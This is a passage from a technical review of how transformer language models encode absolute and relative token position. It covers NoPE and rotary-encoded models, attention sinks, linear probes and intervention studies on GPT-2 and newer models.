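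They also measured the gradients that push a head to attend to the current or previous token. At the start of training, these were smaller in the NoPE model in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. So the even attention that lets a probe read position also leaves the heads with only small gradients for learning these patterns.

Next, they removed the rotary encoding from a model that had already trained on 14 billion tokens and trained it on another 2 billion. Its perplexity recovered to that of a model trained with rotary encoding on all 16 billion tokens, and was lower than that of a model trained without position encoding from the beginning. They also removed the rotary encoding from an existing 360-million-parameter model that had been trained on 600 billion tokens. After training on fewer than 5 billion more, it regained over 95% of its earlier performance on standard benchmarks.

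A model with only the mask can therefore predict as well as one with rotary encoding, at least at the lengths it was trained on, but it lacks an efficient way to reach that performance. The retraining experiment doesn't show which cue the finished model uses. Its heads could depend on a reciprocal, a straightened version of it, or the similarity of nearby vectors, and perplexity would not distinguish between them.

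### Longer texts and mixed designs

All these cues fade as a text grows, because each new token changes the average less. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out that at position 1,000, evenly averaged states ten tokens apart share 99% of their terms. They studied a newer design that alternates local and global attention layers. Local layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, often with rotary encoding, and global layers attend to the whole text with no position encoding.

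An even average over the last w tokens shares w − d terms with the average d tokens earlier. The similarity between them is therefore

1 − d/w

until it reaches zero at d = w. Position in the text doesn't appear in this formula, so the cue is as sharp at token 8,000 as at token 200. It gives distance within the window but says nothing about absolute position.

In models with up to 350 million parameters, Dawes and colleagues found this pattern in the residual stream before training, and it grew stronger during training. The scores in the global layers hardly depended on distance at first, because random query and key matrices have no tendency to match similar vectors. Early in training, the attention heads learned to use the existing pattern, and the scores became higher for nearby tokens.

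Dawes and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Puvvada and colleagues, whose probes could predict absolute position in models made entirely of global NoPE layers but not in these mixed models. This is a problem for a simple version of the by-product account, because the mixed models also have causal global layers, which could average over the whole text and produce 1/t. The causal mask evidently makes an absolute code possible in a trained model but doesn't guarantee one.

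Removing position encoding from the global layers weakens a model's use of position. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) compared three 665-million-parameter designs trained with the same settings. They altered the hidden states to test whether a model retrieved an item from a list by its place or by its content. With rotary encoding in every layer, 17.6% of answers followed the item's place, against 10.0% when only the local layers had it. Local windows alone didn't cause the drop, because the figure was 19.4% for a model with windows and rotary encoding in every layer. Linear probes also recovered an item's place in the list less accurately when the global layers had no encoding. All three designs had a causal mask, so whatever position information it supplied didn't fully make up for the missing encoding.

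Limited numerical precision also constrains the shape of code a NoPE model can build. Computing an average requires counting the tokens, and a running count in bfloat16 stops at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Software usually keeps such sums in a 32-bit format, where the count stops at about 16.8 million. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) analyses this kind of rounding and proves that a NoPE transformer with fixed precision can't count in cycles over texts of unlimited length, however deep or wide it is. It can't even tell whether a count is odd or even.

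A code that repeated exactly every eight tokens would distinguish odd positions from even ones, so no such model could sustain a helix with that period over unlimited lengths. The theorem doesn't rule out a few turns over 1,024 positions, because a large enough model can handle a limited range case by case. But none of the averaging cues rotates, so a NoPE model would have to learn any rotating code, whereas sinusoids and rotary encoding build rotation in.

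### What the mask explains

A probe can find position in untrained networks, which favours the by-product account of why position is present. The ordered similarities in these networks also go beyond what the attention account predicts before training.

The same experiments give the by-product account much less support on linearity. After one attention layer with random inputs, a linear probe can't recover position. With a special first token, it finds a single direction for position, but the positions crowd together along it. Spacing them evenly requires further computation, such as the feed-forward layer in the existence proof, and the mask doesn't explain why that computation would develop. The results are therefore still consistent with the output account's prediction that an untrained model has no linear code, although that account doesn't explain the non-linear code.

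The mixed models suggest that the architecture first produces a regularity and attention then learns to use it, which combines the by-product and attention accounts. But their heads use similarity between nearby tokens, not a coordinate that increases with t. Attention's need for relative distance is therefore a weaker argument for a linear position code than it first appears, because a model can meet that need without one.

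## Do models with rotary encoding hold absolute position in their hidden states?

Models with rotary encoding and a causal mask hold absolute position in the residual stream. Rotary encoding gives every attention head the relative distance between tokens, so working out that distance can't be the only reason for a position code. The code's shape is much less well known than that of GPT-2's helix.

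### How the rotation works

Su and colleagues introduced rotary encoding in 2021. The method divides each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position m it rotates the point about the origin by the angle mθ. Write R(m) for the matrix that does this. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so, as Li sets out,

R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(n − m)

and the dot product of a query q at position m with a key k at position n is

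(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = qᵀR(m)ᵀR(n)k = qᵀR(n − m)k

The two positions affect the result only through their difference. Suppose θ is 10° per token, and the query and the key are both (1, 0) before rotation.

| Positions of query and key | Rotated query | Rotated key | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | (−0.174, 0.985) | (0.342, 0.940) | 0.866 |
| 110 and 107 | (0.940, 0.342) | (0.985, −0.174) | 0.866 |

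The rotated vectors differ between the two rows, but the angle between query and key is 30° in both, and cos 30° is 0.866.

At this speed a pair returns to its starting angle every 36 tokens, so it can't tell a distance of 3 from a distance of 39. Rotary encoding therefore gives each pair its own speed. In a head with d dimensions, pair r turns by

θ_r = 10,000^(−2r/d) radians per token, for r = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

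With 128 dimensions, the fastest of the 64 pairs completes a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. In Llama 2, which was trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, 46 pairs complete at least one turn within that length and 18 don't. The score is the sum of the pairs' contributions, each of which oscillates with distance, so, as Li notes, it needn't fall steadily as tokens get further apart.

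A rotated query depends on absolute position, but the model uses it only to compute attention scores. The values usually stay unrotated, and the layer adds a weighted average of them to the residual stream. Absolute position can therefore enter the residual stream only through the attention weights.

Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, shows that a head can attend by position using only a constant entry in the residual stream. Suppose one entry of every hidden state is always 1. The key matrix can turn this entry into the vector (1, 0, 1, 0, …) for every token. The query matrix can produce the same vector, rotated back by one step and multiplied by a strength α. The score is then highest for the previous token, whatever the words are. In a 64-dimensional head, the previous token's score is about 1.1α higher than its neighbours' before the usual division by √64.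 The previous token gets nearly four times a neighbour's attention weight when α is 10, and almost all the weight when α is 100. Wendler remarks that real previous-token heads usually resemble the α = 100 case.

In a rotary model, the queries and keys include the shift map of sense (c), and one constant entry is enough to use it. Under the simple form of the attention account, such a model therefore doesn't need to build an absolute position code.

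### How absolute position gets in

The rotation makes scores depend on distance, but attention averages the values using softmax weights. Count positions from 0, and suppose that the score depends only on distance through some function f. The weight that token i gives to token j is then

a_ij = exp(f(i − j)) / Z_i, where Z_i = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point out that Z_i depends on absolute position, because under the causal mask it sums more terms for later tokens. If f(d) = −0.1d, for example, Z_i reaches 39% of its limit at the fifth token, 92% at the 25th and over 99.9% at the 100th. A token at a given distance therefore gets more weight near the start of a text than later on.

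A change in attention weights changes the hidden states only if the tokens have different values. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) fed several models a text made of one repeated word. They were studying attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention from all later tokens. The sink is usually the first token. GPT-2 still had a sink on the repeated text, but Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding, and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, did not. Fu and colleagues conclude that rotary encoding and ALiBi make attention weights sensitive to position but don't embed position in hidden states.

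The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion. When the input repeats a single token, attention in a rotary model averages identical values, as it does in a NoPE model. Every token then has the same hidden state, even if the model builds a strong position code from ordinary text. In GPT-2, the learned position table makes the repeated tokens differ from the start.

With ordinary text, position can enter through a head that attends more to some words than to others. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) constructs a head that gives higher scores to tokens with a larger value of some feature x, and copies x into its output. Suppose x is random with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score equals x. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output averages 0. The second token attends to two tokens and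 gives more weight to the one with the larger x, which raises the average to about 0.36. At later positions the average rises towards 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks roughly as 2.7/t at position t. This gives a position code in one direction without any special first token. The steps are as uneven as those of the reciprocal code, so it satisfies sense (b) but not sense (a).

A special first token is another source of absolute position. Under the causal mask it attends only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on which token it is. Llama and Mistral models start every text with the same marker. When Ruscio and colleagues ran eight different texts through Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, each model produced exactly the same vector for the marker every time. In the middle layers, this vector was about 14 times as long as a typical vector later in the text. The attention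 sink depends more on the marker than on its position, since moving the marker to position 8 created a strong sink there. In Qwen 2.5, which has no such marker, whichever token comes first becomes the sink.

A strong sink could even make the position code nearly linear. Suppose a head's score for the first token is higher by s than its score for every other token. Counting the first position as t = 1, the weight on the first token is

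1 / (1 + (t − 1)·e^(−s))

When s = 0 this is 1/t. When s = 10, the weight falls only from 1 to 0.957 over 1,000 positions, and the last step is less than 10% smaller than the first. The first token dominates the denominator, so the denominator hardly changes and the total weight on the other tokens grows almost in proportion to their number. The head's output then moves in nearly equal steps along a fixed direction, as sense (a) requires, without a feed-forward layer. But the movement is small, and a preference for recent tokens would make it level off earlier. No published study seems to have tested whether trained models count this way.

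GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, achieves a similar effect by adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator. The weights on the real tokens then sum to less than one, by an amount that depends on the number of tokens. Identical tokens can therefore have different hidden states. Fu and colleagues found that this model kept its sink when one word was repeated.

### Position in the averages

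Dong and colleagues averaged hidden states over 32,000 texts at each position. If the hidden states contained no information about absolute position, these averages would be the same at every position, apart from sampling noise. Their main models are versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, each trained on another 50 billion tokens with a different position scheme. After the first layer of the rotary version, only about the first four tokens had averages clearly different from the rest. By the seventh layer, all positions were spread evenly in a plot of the principal components. The first-layer pattern also appears in Llama 3 8B, Yi 9B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which also use rotary encoding.

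The even spread hints at sense (a), since a reciprocal code would crowd most positions together. But a plot of principal components can't show that the steps are equal, and Dong and colleagues didn't fit a linear probe. The code may also be weak, since position seems to account for only a small part of Llama 2's hidden states.

To find the source of the code, Dong and colleagues changed the values that attention reads from the earliest tokens. They subtracted from each value only the part specific to its position, which is the average value at that position minus the average over all positions. They then compared the new average hidden states at later positions with the original ones.

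| Model | Cosine with the original averages | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, rotary | 0.17 | 6.06 | over 1,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.21 | 6.74 | over 1,000 |
| Yi 9B | 0.54 | 7.08 | over 1,000 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.74 | 7.97 | 217 |

With the same change to later tokens, up to position 256, the cosine stayed at 0.99 or higher and perplexity barely changed or improved slightly. Dong and colleagues conclude that the first few tokens anchor the position code of the rest.

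The most extreme numbers probably overstate this. Subtracting the whole average vector from the early tokens' values, including the part common to all positions, removes the same position information and more, yet it did far less damage, with a cosine of 0.85 and a perplexity of 12.28 in TinyLlama. The attention sink is a likely reason. Fu and colleagues found that the entries of a sink's value vector vary much less than those of other tokens' value vectors, so a head can put most of its weight on the sink without adding much to the residual stream. Subtracting only the positional part replaces the sink's value with a nearly ordinary one, and every head that relies on the sink then adds a large, unusual vector to every token.

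Models with a limited attention window offer cleaner evidence, because nothing has to be removed. When each token can attend only to the last 512, Dong and colleagues find that the number of positions with a distinct average hidden state grows by 512 with each layer. Position information therefore spreads from the start of the text, one window per layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why the start remains influential in rotary models without a window. Rotation can favour nearby tokens within one layer, but over many layers the causal mask's bias towards early tokens counteracts this.

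### Absolute position in attention scores

Ruscio and colleagues measured whether absolute position affects attention scores in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, using 64 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia. For each head they sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens and predicted the score from distance alone, with a separate free number for every distance. This baseline can fit any function of distance, including the sums of waves that rotary encoding produces. They then added the two positions i and j as predictors. The leakage is the increase in explained variance:

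ΔR² = R²(distance, i and j) − R²(distance only)

The leakage is small on average but far from zero near the start of a text. Each cell below gives the leakage with the causal mask, then after removing the mask.

| Position of the query | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 / 0.114 | 0.254 / 0.050 | 0.313 / 0.161 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 / 0.090 | 0.065 / 0.015 | 0.070 / 0.078 |
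| 12–24 | 0.032 / 0.036 | 0.027 / 0.005 | 0.036 / 0.033 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 / 0.005 | 0.007 / 0.001 | 0.008 / 0.002 |
| Mean over heads, whole passage | 0.0143 / 0.0051 | 0.0153 / 0.0014 | 0.0182 / 0.0022 |

In Llama 3.2 1B, random tokens gave nearly the same average leakage as natural text, so the effect doesn't depend on what the passages mean.

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the leakage that disappears when the mask is removed to the softmax denominator, and the rest to position information in the residual stream. This division doesn't quite match their measure, because ΔR² describes scores, which a head computes before the denominator acts. The denominator can affect only the scores of later layers, by changing the hidden states they receive. Rotation adds only information about distance, so any systematic effect of absolute position on the scores has to come from the hidden states behind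 the queries and keys. All of the leakage is therefore evidence of position in the residual stream.

Leakage may not be evidence of a code that distinguishes many positions. Once the baseline accounts for distance, i and j together add only one linear term, and an attention sink is enough to make that term useful. For example, suppose a head gives the first token a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0. Its leakage is 0.012 if all pairs in a 256-token passage count equally, close to the averages in the table, and 0.43 over the first five queries. Its scores separate the first token from the rest but are the same for positions 50 and 100. Sinks can't explain all the leakage, though. This hypothetical head's leakage falls roughly as 3/T for a passage of T tokens. In the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, Ruscio and colleagues found that leakage stayed level up to about 80 tokens and then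 fell more slowly, as T^(−0.52).

They tested the first token's contribution in Llama 3.2 3B with the mask removed. Replacing the start marker's embedding with that of a random token reduced the leakage at positions 0 to 4 from 0.115 to 0.068. But replacing the first token's vector at every layer with an average from the middle of the text raised the leakage to 0.147. They attribute the rise to differences that this replacement introduces between texts. Removing the mask also weakens the test's link to their explanation, because the first token then attends to the whole text and its vector is no longer fixed.

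The split between the two sources is also uncertain because it assumes that the two parts simply add together. It also requires removing the mask from models trained with one, without retraining them, which may change the hidden states in ways that have little to do with the denominator.

The two estimates of the residual stream's share also differ. Dividing the average leakage without the mask by the average with it gives 35% for Llama 3.2 3B and 12% for Mistral. Computing the ratio for each layer and then averaging gives 62% and 66%. How the layers are weighted can't explain the gap, because the ratio of the averages must lie between the lowest and highest layer ratios, and Ruscio and colleagues report ratios of roughly 50% or more in every layer of both models. Their finding that the share grows from 18% to 35% between the 1B and 3B Llama models is based on the lower estimates, so it needs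 the same caution.

### Removing one direction

The experiment most relevant to linearity used Llama 3.2 1B. Ruscio and colleagues found the direction in the residual stream that best predicts a token's position and set every hidden state's component along it to zero. Average leakage fell by 3%. Switching off 52 random heads, about a tenth of the total, reduced it by 17%, and switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the sink reduced it by 8%. They conclude that the position information in the residual stream is spread over many directions.

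If attention scores got their information about absolute position mainly from a single straight axis, and the probe had found that axis, removing it should have eliminated most of the leakage. The 3% drop is evidence against both conditions holding together. Position information encoded along a helix or another curve in several dimensions could remain, because removing one direction leaves the others. Sense (b) allows for this, so the small drop doesn't show that the position subspace is large.

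The direction that best predicts position may also differ from the direction in which position is stored. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, t + n and n, where t is the position and n varies with the words. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives t exactly, so the best probe reads along (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves t/2 + n in both entries. A linear probe can no longer recover t exactly, but both entries still depend on it, so an attention head can still respond to position.

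The comparison with random heads is also uneven, because removing one of 2,048 dimensions is a much smaller change than switching off a tenth of the heads. Removing a random direction would have been a closer control. The projection also applies at a single layer, so it can't affect scores in earlier layers, and later layers may restore what it removed. If much of the leakage comes from recognising the first token, removing a direction fitted to predict position across the whole passage would do little to reduce it. A model could therefore have a good linear position code and still show a drop of only 3%.

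Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, compared two six-layer models trained to judge the distance between two marked words. Both received absolute position vectors at the input, and one also used rotary encoding. At each layer, the researchers subtracted either the input position vectors or random vectors of the same length. In the model without rotary encoding, subtracting the position vectors did more harm than subtracting random ones at every layer. With rotary encoding, the difference disappeared after the second layer.

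Gu and colleagues conclude that rotary encoding suppresses position directions in the hidden states. However, their test covers only the original input vectors, and a layer could have moved the same information to other directions. The evidence is stronger that the later layers no longer depended on the input code. The attention account predicts this for a task that requires only relative distance, since rotary heads can supply it. In the study's rotary-only model, a single first-layer head supplied most of this information, and switching it off cut accuracy by about 60 percentage points.

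### What linear probes have found

*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* includes a linear probe of absolute position in a six-layer encoder with rotary encoding and no causal mask. R² was 0.10 in the first layer, peaked at 0.32 in the third and fell to 0.06 in the last. In the same kind of encoder with a learned position table, it was 0.99 in the first two layers. A low R² rules out a clear straight line or gentle arc, but not a code that winds repeatedly or one that rises equally towards both ends of the text. The rotary encoder represented how far each token was through its own sentence better, with an R² of up to 0.73. Punctuation and grammar provide clues to that, so it needn't involve counting from the start of the text.

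The contrast with Dong and colleagues' models fits the by-product account. Both sets of models use rotary encoding, but only those with a causal mask treat early and late tokens differently throughout the text. An encoder can get absolute position only from the ends of the text, where tokens have neighbours on just one side. If its heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, the effect of each end fades within a short distance.

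The same cue is more useful in images, where no patch is very far from an edge. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that rotary models for images build up absolute position through attention, using the edge of the image as a reference point. When the experimenters removed all the rotations from four such models, probes for position did no better than chance. In the language models, by contrast, removing the rotations raised Ruscio and colleagues' measure to between 2.1 and 3.2 times its original value. Rotation is the image models' only source of position because they have no causal mask. The language models also get position from the mask, and Ruscio and colleagues suggest that rotation partly hides the position information in queries and keys.

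Linear probes of rotary models with a causal mask are rarer. *Shifting Mechanisms* reports one, fitted halfway through 30-layer models on lists of 20 sentences that each put an object in a box. The probe predicted a sentence's place in the list from the hidden state at the letter naming the box. The objects were shuffled between lists so that an object's name gave no clue to its place. But the probe sorts hidden states into 20 classes, and a linear classifier can succeed whether the position code is reciprocal or a straight line. Telling these apart requires a regression on the token's position, and nobody seems to have published one for a causal rotary model.

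## Which parts of the model read the position code?

Researchers fit a probe after training, so it can pick up a pattern that no layer of the model uses. The clearest case is an untrained network, where probes find position even though no head has learned to use it. To show that a trained model uses its position code, researchers have to intervene by changing the code partway through the network and leaving everything else as it was. If a head then loses its attention pattern, it depended on something in the part they changed.

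Interventions have limits too. The edited directions may contain more than position, and a head that still works after the edit may get position information from elsewhere.

### Blurring GPT-2's table

The most detailed experiments, from August 2023, concern previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. Such a head attends mainly to the token just before the current one and copies information from it. Later heads need this copy to continue a repeated phrase. If "ninja" appears again after "ninja turtle", they attend to "turtle" because it followed the first "ninja".

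In 69 of the model's 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than a token at any other distance. Most of these heads follow this pattern only loosely. In heads L2H2 and L3H3 (layer and head numbers start at 0), the second most attended distance gets about a third as much attention as the previous token, and in L4H11 about a hundredth as much.

Averaging the rows of GPT-2's position table in groups of ten hardly changes the model's output, even though ten consecutive tokens then have identical position vectors. This tests whether a previous-token head works by matching the current token's row with the row before. When a prompt asks the model to copy "apple orange", it still predicts "apple" with over 99% probability, and "orange" if the words are reversed. The three heads also keep their attention patterns. Groups of 5 or 20 also do little harm, and performance starts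 to break down only at around 50 or 100.

The missing detail comes from the causal mask. Suppose an early head attends evenly to all the tokens so far, and one coordinate of the table equals the position. After blurring, positions 100 to 109 all have the value 104.5 in that coordinate, but the head's average over the tokens so far still changes at every token.

| Position | Blurred value | Average so far, original table | Average so far, blurred table |
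|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104.5 | 50.00 | 50.04 |
| 101 | 104.5 | 50.50 | 50.58 |
| 102 | 104.5 | 51.00 | 51.10 |
| 109 | 104.5 | 54.50 | 54.50 |

One layer of even attention thus turns the staircase back into an almost regular slope. A second experiment leaves the table intact but stops every fifth token from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupts L4H11's pattern, so the head depends on what earlier attention layers have added to the residual stream. GPT-2 may still use the table for a token's rough position, but it doesn't need the table's fine detail to order neighbouring tokens.

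### How the early heads find the previous token

To see what the early layers add, one can give GPT-2 a text that repeats one word 1,024 times. The hidden states at each layer then differ only by position, so subtracting their average leaves the position code at that layer. The code is almost the same whichever word is repeated.

At layer 2 this code is again a helix, in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the table. The angles between the two subspaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees, where 0 would mean a shared direction and 90 a direction with no overlap. But the curve takes a different path through that space, so a probe fitted to the table could give wrong positions at layer 2.

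Head L2H2 reads this second helix along its tangent. Around the current position, its scores before the mask and softmax rise steadily from earlier to later tokens, and the mask then removes the tokens after the current one. On a slow helix, a query along the tangent separates neighbours far better than one pointing straight at the target, as the earlier calculation for a circle showed.

On its own, this slope would give the current token the highest score. But the head also lowers the score of any token whose vector matches the current token's. The current token always matches itself, so the previous token is left with the highest score. This also explains why the head has trouble picking out the previous token when the same word occurs twice in a row, since the previous token then matches too.

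The score has to rise by ln 3, or about 1.1, per token for the previous token to get three times as much weight as the one before it. If the weights keep falling by the same factor further back, the previous token gets two thirds of the total. The hundredfold ratio in L4H11 would need a rise of 4.6 per token.

L4H11's scores have a separate peak one token back, so the head doesn't rely on such a slope. It seems to combine signals from at least six earlier heads (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7) that have already moved information from each token to the next. L4H11 can presumably match this information with the original. Blurring the position code in the hidden states, again in groups of ten, supports this account. It badly damages L2H2's pattern when done just before that head, but does very little to L4H11's pattern when done just before L4H11.

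L4H11's output affects GPT-2's predictions. In one copying prompt, the model gave "turtle" a probability of 99% after "ninja". Redirecting L4H11's attention so that "pirate" appeared to follow "ninja", and doubling the head's output, lowered "turtle" to 26% and raised "pirate" to 65%. Redirecting the attention without doubling the output had little effect, possibly because later layers also use the early heads directly.

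These results are good evidence that some heads read position through a linear map, but they support sense (c) more than sense (a). The tangent to a helix points in a different direction at each position, so no single direction w would work for every query. The head needs a fixed matrix that maps the code at position i to the tangent at i. Any code with a fixed shift map has such a matrix G, because its rate of change at every position t is G·p_t.

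The helix gives a steeper slope than a straight line would, but the experiments don't show that L2H2 needs a helix. Blurring a straight line in groups of ten would also remove the slope between neighbours, and a straight line combined with the same suppression of the current token would also pick out the previous one.

### What GPT-2's weights can read

Weights give a broader view than experiments on a few heads because they show which directions a layer can read. In GPT-2 small's first attention layer, the query and key matrices align with the leading directions of the position table much more than expected by chance.

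Replacing the full hidden states with the positional mean vectors isolates the part of an attention score that depends only on position. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, this part is largest at the current token for over 80% of positions. A previous-token head has to overcome this bias toward the current token.

This figure doesn't measure how large the preference is. A head's positional part could peak at the current token by a tiny margin and make no difference once the words are included. The peak also doesn't show how the head reads the curve. Among the tokens the mask allows, a positional score that rises up to token i is highest at i, and so is the score from a query that points straight at token i.

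*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* separates position from words in a different way. The softmax exponentiates scores, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so

exp(position part + word part) = exp(position part) · exp(word part)

Dividing the first factor by its sum over all available tokens gives the attention pattern the head would have if every token were identical. In the first layer, the current word affects this pattern only slightly.

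*Positional kernels of attention heads*, a 2025 post, describes three kinds of positional attention pattern: sharp decay over nearby tokens, slow decay, and even attention across the whole text. The patterns keep their shape as the query moves, which is easy to achieve with a position code that has a fixed shift map. A separate analysis of the first-layer weights, which fully accounts for layer normalisation, also finds that nearby tokens get more attention whatever the words are.

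The even heads are the kind that can rebuild a blurred table. However, this analysis only describes what the heads compute from position information and does not test what happens when they lose that information. The kernels also rest on the assumption that each head uses a fixed set of position vectors for its keys.

### Counting words and characters

Token position isn't always the most useful coordinate. Common words are often a single token, while rarer ones are split into several, so a head can't always find the previous word by attending a fixed number of tokens back. Earlier work on GPT-2 small found heads that pass on whether a name came first or second in a sentence. Researchers could swap this information between sentences with the names at different token positions, which suggests the heads weren't passing on the token position itself.

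*Tiny Mech Interp Projects* looked for a similar count of words. Each prompt had a fixed opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A linear classifier predicted each word's place among the seven from the hidden state at the word's last token after layer 3, and was tested on words that weren't in its training data. When token position was held fixed, its predictions leaned strongly towards the correct word number, but they were much less accurate for later words.

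The post describes this as a few hours of rough work and doesn't report an accuracy. One of the two confounds it lists is token position, which the experiment didn't balance across the seven classes. If the sixth token after the opening ends a word, that word is the third about half the time, so the classifier can often guess the class from token position alone.

The other confound is word length. In these prompts, a last token that begins with a space must be a whole word. If it is the sixth token, it is as likely to be the fourth word as the third, because a short word leaves room for more words before it. A classifier could combine the two clues without finding a count of words. The post did not try changing the directions the classifier used, so it is unknown whether GPT-2 reads them.

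Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) performed the best intervention on a count of this kind, using a newer and larger model. Their paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break. It isn't given the length of each token, so no position scheme can supply this count.

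A linear probe after layer 1 recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, almost exactly the R² of a straight line fitted to half a cosine wave. The code is curved. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged hidden states at each count from 1 to 150, six directions accounted for 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a helix-like shape in the first three.

They then tested whether the model uses this code. Removing the leading directions at one early layer did substantial harm only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, they took a line of 42 characters and, across three early layers and the last two tokens, replaced the average vector for its count with the average for other counts. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting a subspace can do damage for many reasons, so the second test is stronger evidence.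 It moved the code to another point on the same curve, and the model's behavior changed in the specific way expected.

Certain attention heads read this curve by comparing it with a similar one, which stores the width of each line at the line break that ends it. Their query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly greater than i. The heads then attend to the line break when the current line is nearly full. The shift is the same for every width, so this works for both short and long lines.

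One such head isn't enough, since its output is similar for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Together, several heads with different shifts give a precise estimate. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve by the same two limits of a straight-line position code, whose scores have no peak at a chosen offset and whose neighbouring points lie too close together.

Attention also builds the count. The outputs of five heads in the first layer each lie close to a straight ray, and their sum is a curve that predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

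*The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar curve in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models. The curve makes a single turn over a generated chain of reasoning. Switching off the heads most responsible for it made the generated text much longer. But these heads may have other functions, and smooth data easily produce a single slow turn. Replacing the natural curve with an artificial helix made the reasoning collapse. The paper's explanation is that the replacement also disrupted information about numbers encoded in the same directions.

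### Feed-forward layers as readers

GPT-2's first feed-forward layer seems to make little use of the position table. Its incoming weights line up with the directions in which token vectors vary most and overlap little with the leading position directions. This is consistent with the layer processing a word the same way at every position, but the finding may not hold for later layers.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) finds position-dependent neurons in feed-forward layers. It records how often each neuron is active at each position and calculates the mutual information between activity and position, which is zero when a neuron is equally active at every position. It counts a neuron as positional if this value is above 0.05. Some of these neurons are active only at the first few positions, whatever the text.

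The threshold is fairly low. A neuron that is always active over the first 1% of a text and never afterwards scores 0.056 with natural logarithms. It could reach that score by responding to the unusual hidden states at the start of a text, without reading a code that separates position 500 from 600. A neuron that responds to a stretch in the middle of the text is better evidence of a code that runs through the whole text.

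A feed-forward layer could also use the curve to measure distance. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally*, a post from October 2025, gives a simplified version of a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use for the distance between two occurrences of the same token. Suppose the occurrences are at positions a and b, fairly close together. Two attention heads write the difference between their position vectors into the residual stream. Over a short stretch, a smooth curve is nearly straight, so

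p_b − p_a ≈ (b − a)·τ

where τ is the step from one position to the next in that part of the curve. Taking the dot product with τ and dividing by its squared length gives b − a.

The direction of τ changes along the curve, so one linear map can't do this everywhere. The construction therefore places marker points along the curve and gives each a pair of neurons. In simplified form, their activities are

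max(0, g + δ) and max(0, g − δ)

Here g is large near the marker and strongly negative elsewhere, while δ is small and proportional to the distance. Near the marker, both neurons are active and their difference is 2δ. Elsewhere, both are zero. The subtraction cancels any noise in g.

On a circle with a period of 512 tokens and a marker at one of the two positions, this method gives 9.97 for a true distance of 10, but only 77 for a distance of 100. It works for short distances on any smooth curve that doesn't pass close to itself. If position ran along a straight axis, as in sense (a), one linear map would give the distance and the layer wouldn't need the markers. The construction explains how such a mechanism could work, but the post doesn't include an intervention to confirm that GPT-2 depends on it. The post acknowledges that noise is a weakness where one marker takes over from another.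 The number of markers also grows with the length of the curve.

### Rotary models have another place to read from

Previous-token heads in rotary models can get the distance between tokens from the rotation of queries and keys. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) found that in Pythia-410m, a rotary model from 2023, the attention scores of the strongest previous-token heads, averaged over many texts, peak one token back and oscillate with distance. GPT-2's early heads need a slope and a suppressed current token to get a similar result.

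Each rotating pair of entries contributes a cosine and a sine of the distance to the score. The cosine is the same one token back as one token ahead, but the sine changes sign, so only the sine distinguishes the two directions. Removing the sine from a head's scores therefore tests whether the head depends on that distinction. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* found that the sine's importance was concentrated in some heads and didn't increase smoothly from head to head. The causal mask may be one reason other heads depend on it less. If a head's score peaks equally at the previous and next tokens, the head still attends to the previous one, because the mask hides the next.

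The weights also differ between encoding schemes. On a measure that the paper calculates for every head, the top previous-token heads rank in the bottom quarter of their model if it uses a learned table or ALiBi, and in the top fifth if it uses rotary encoding. L2H2 in GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to how a rotary model attends to the previous token.

Attention sinks are the main case in which rotary heads seem to read position from the residual stream. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position, in texts with no start marker. The sink didn't weaken substantially in any of five models, so the heads must identify the first token some other way, most likely by its unusual hidden state. But this only separates the first token from the rest, which doesn't require a helix. In the closest test for position in general, Ruscio and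 colleagues removed a single direction from Llama 3.2 1B. Attention scores lost very little of their dependence on absolute position.

### Did attention give the code its form?

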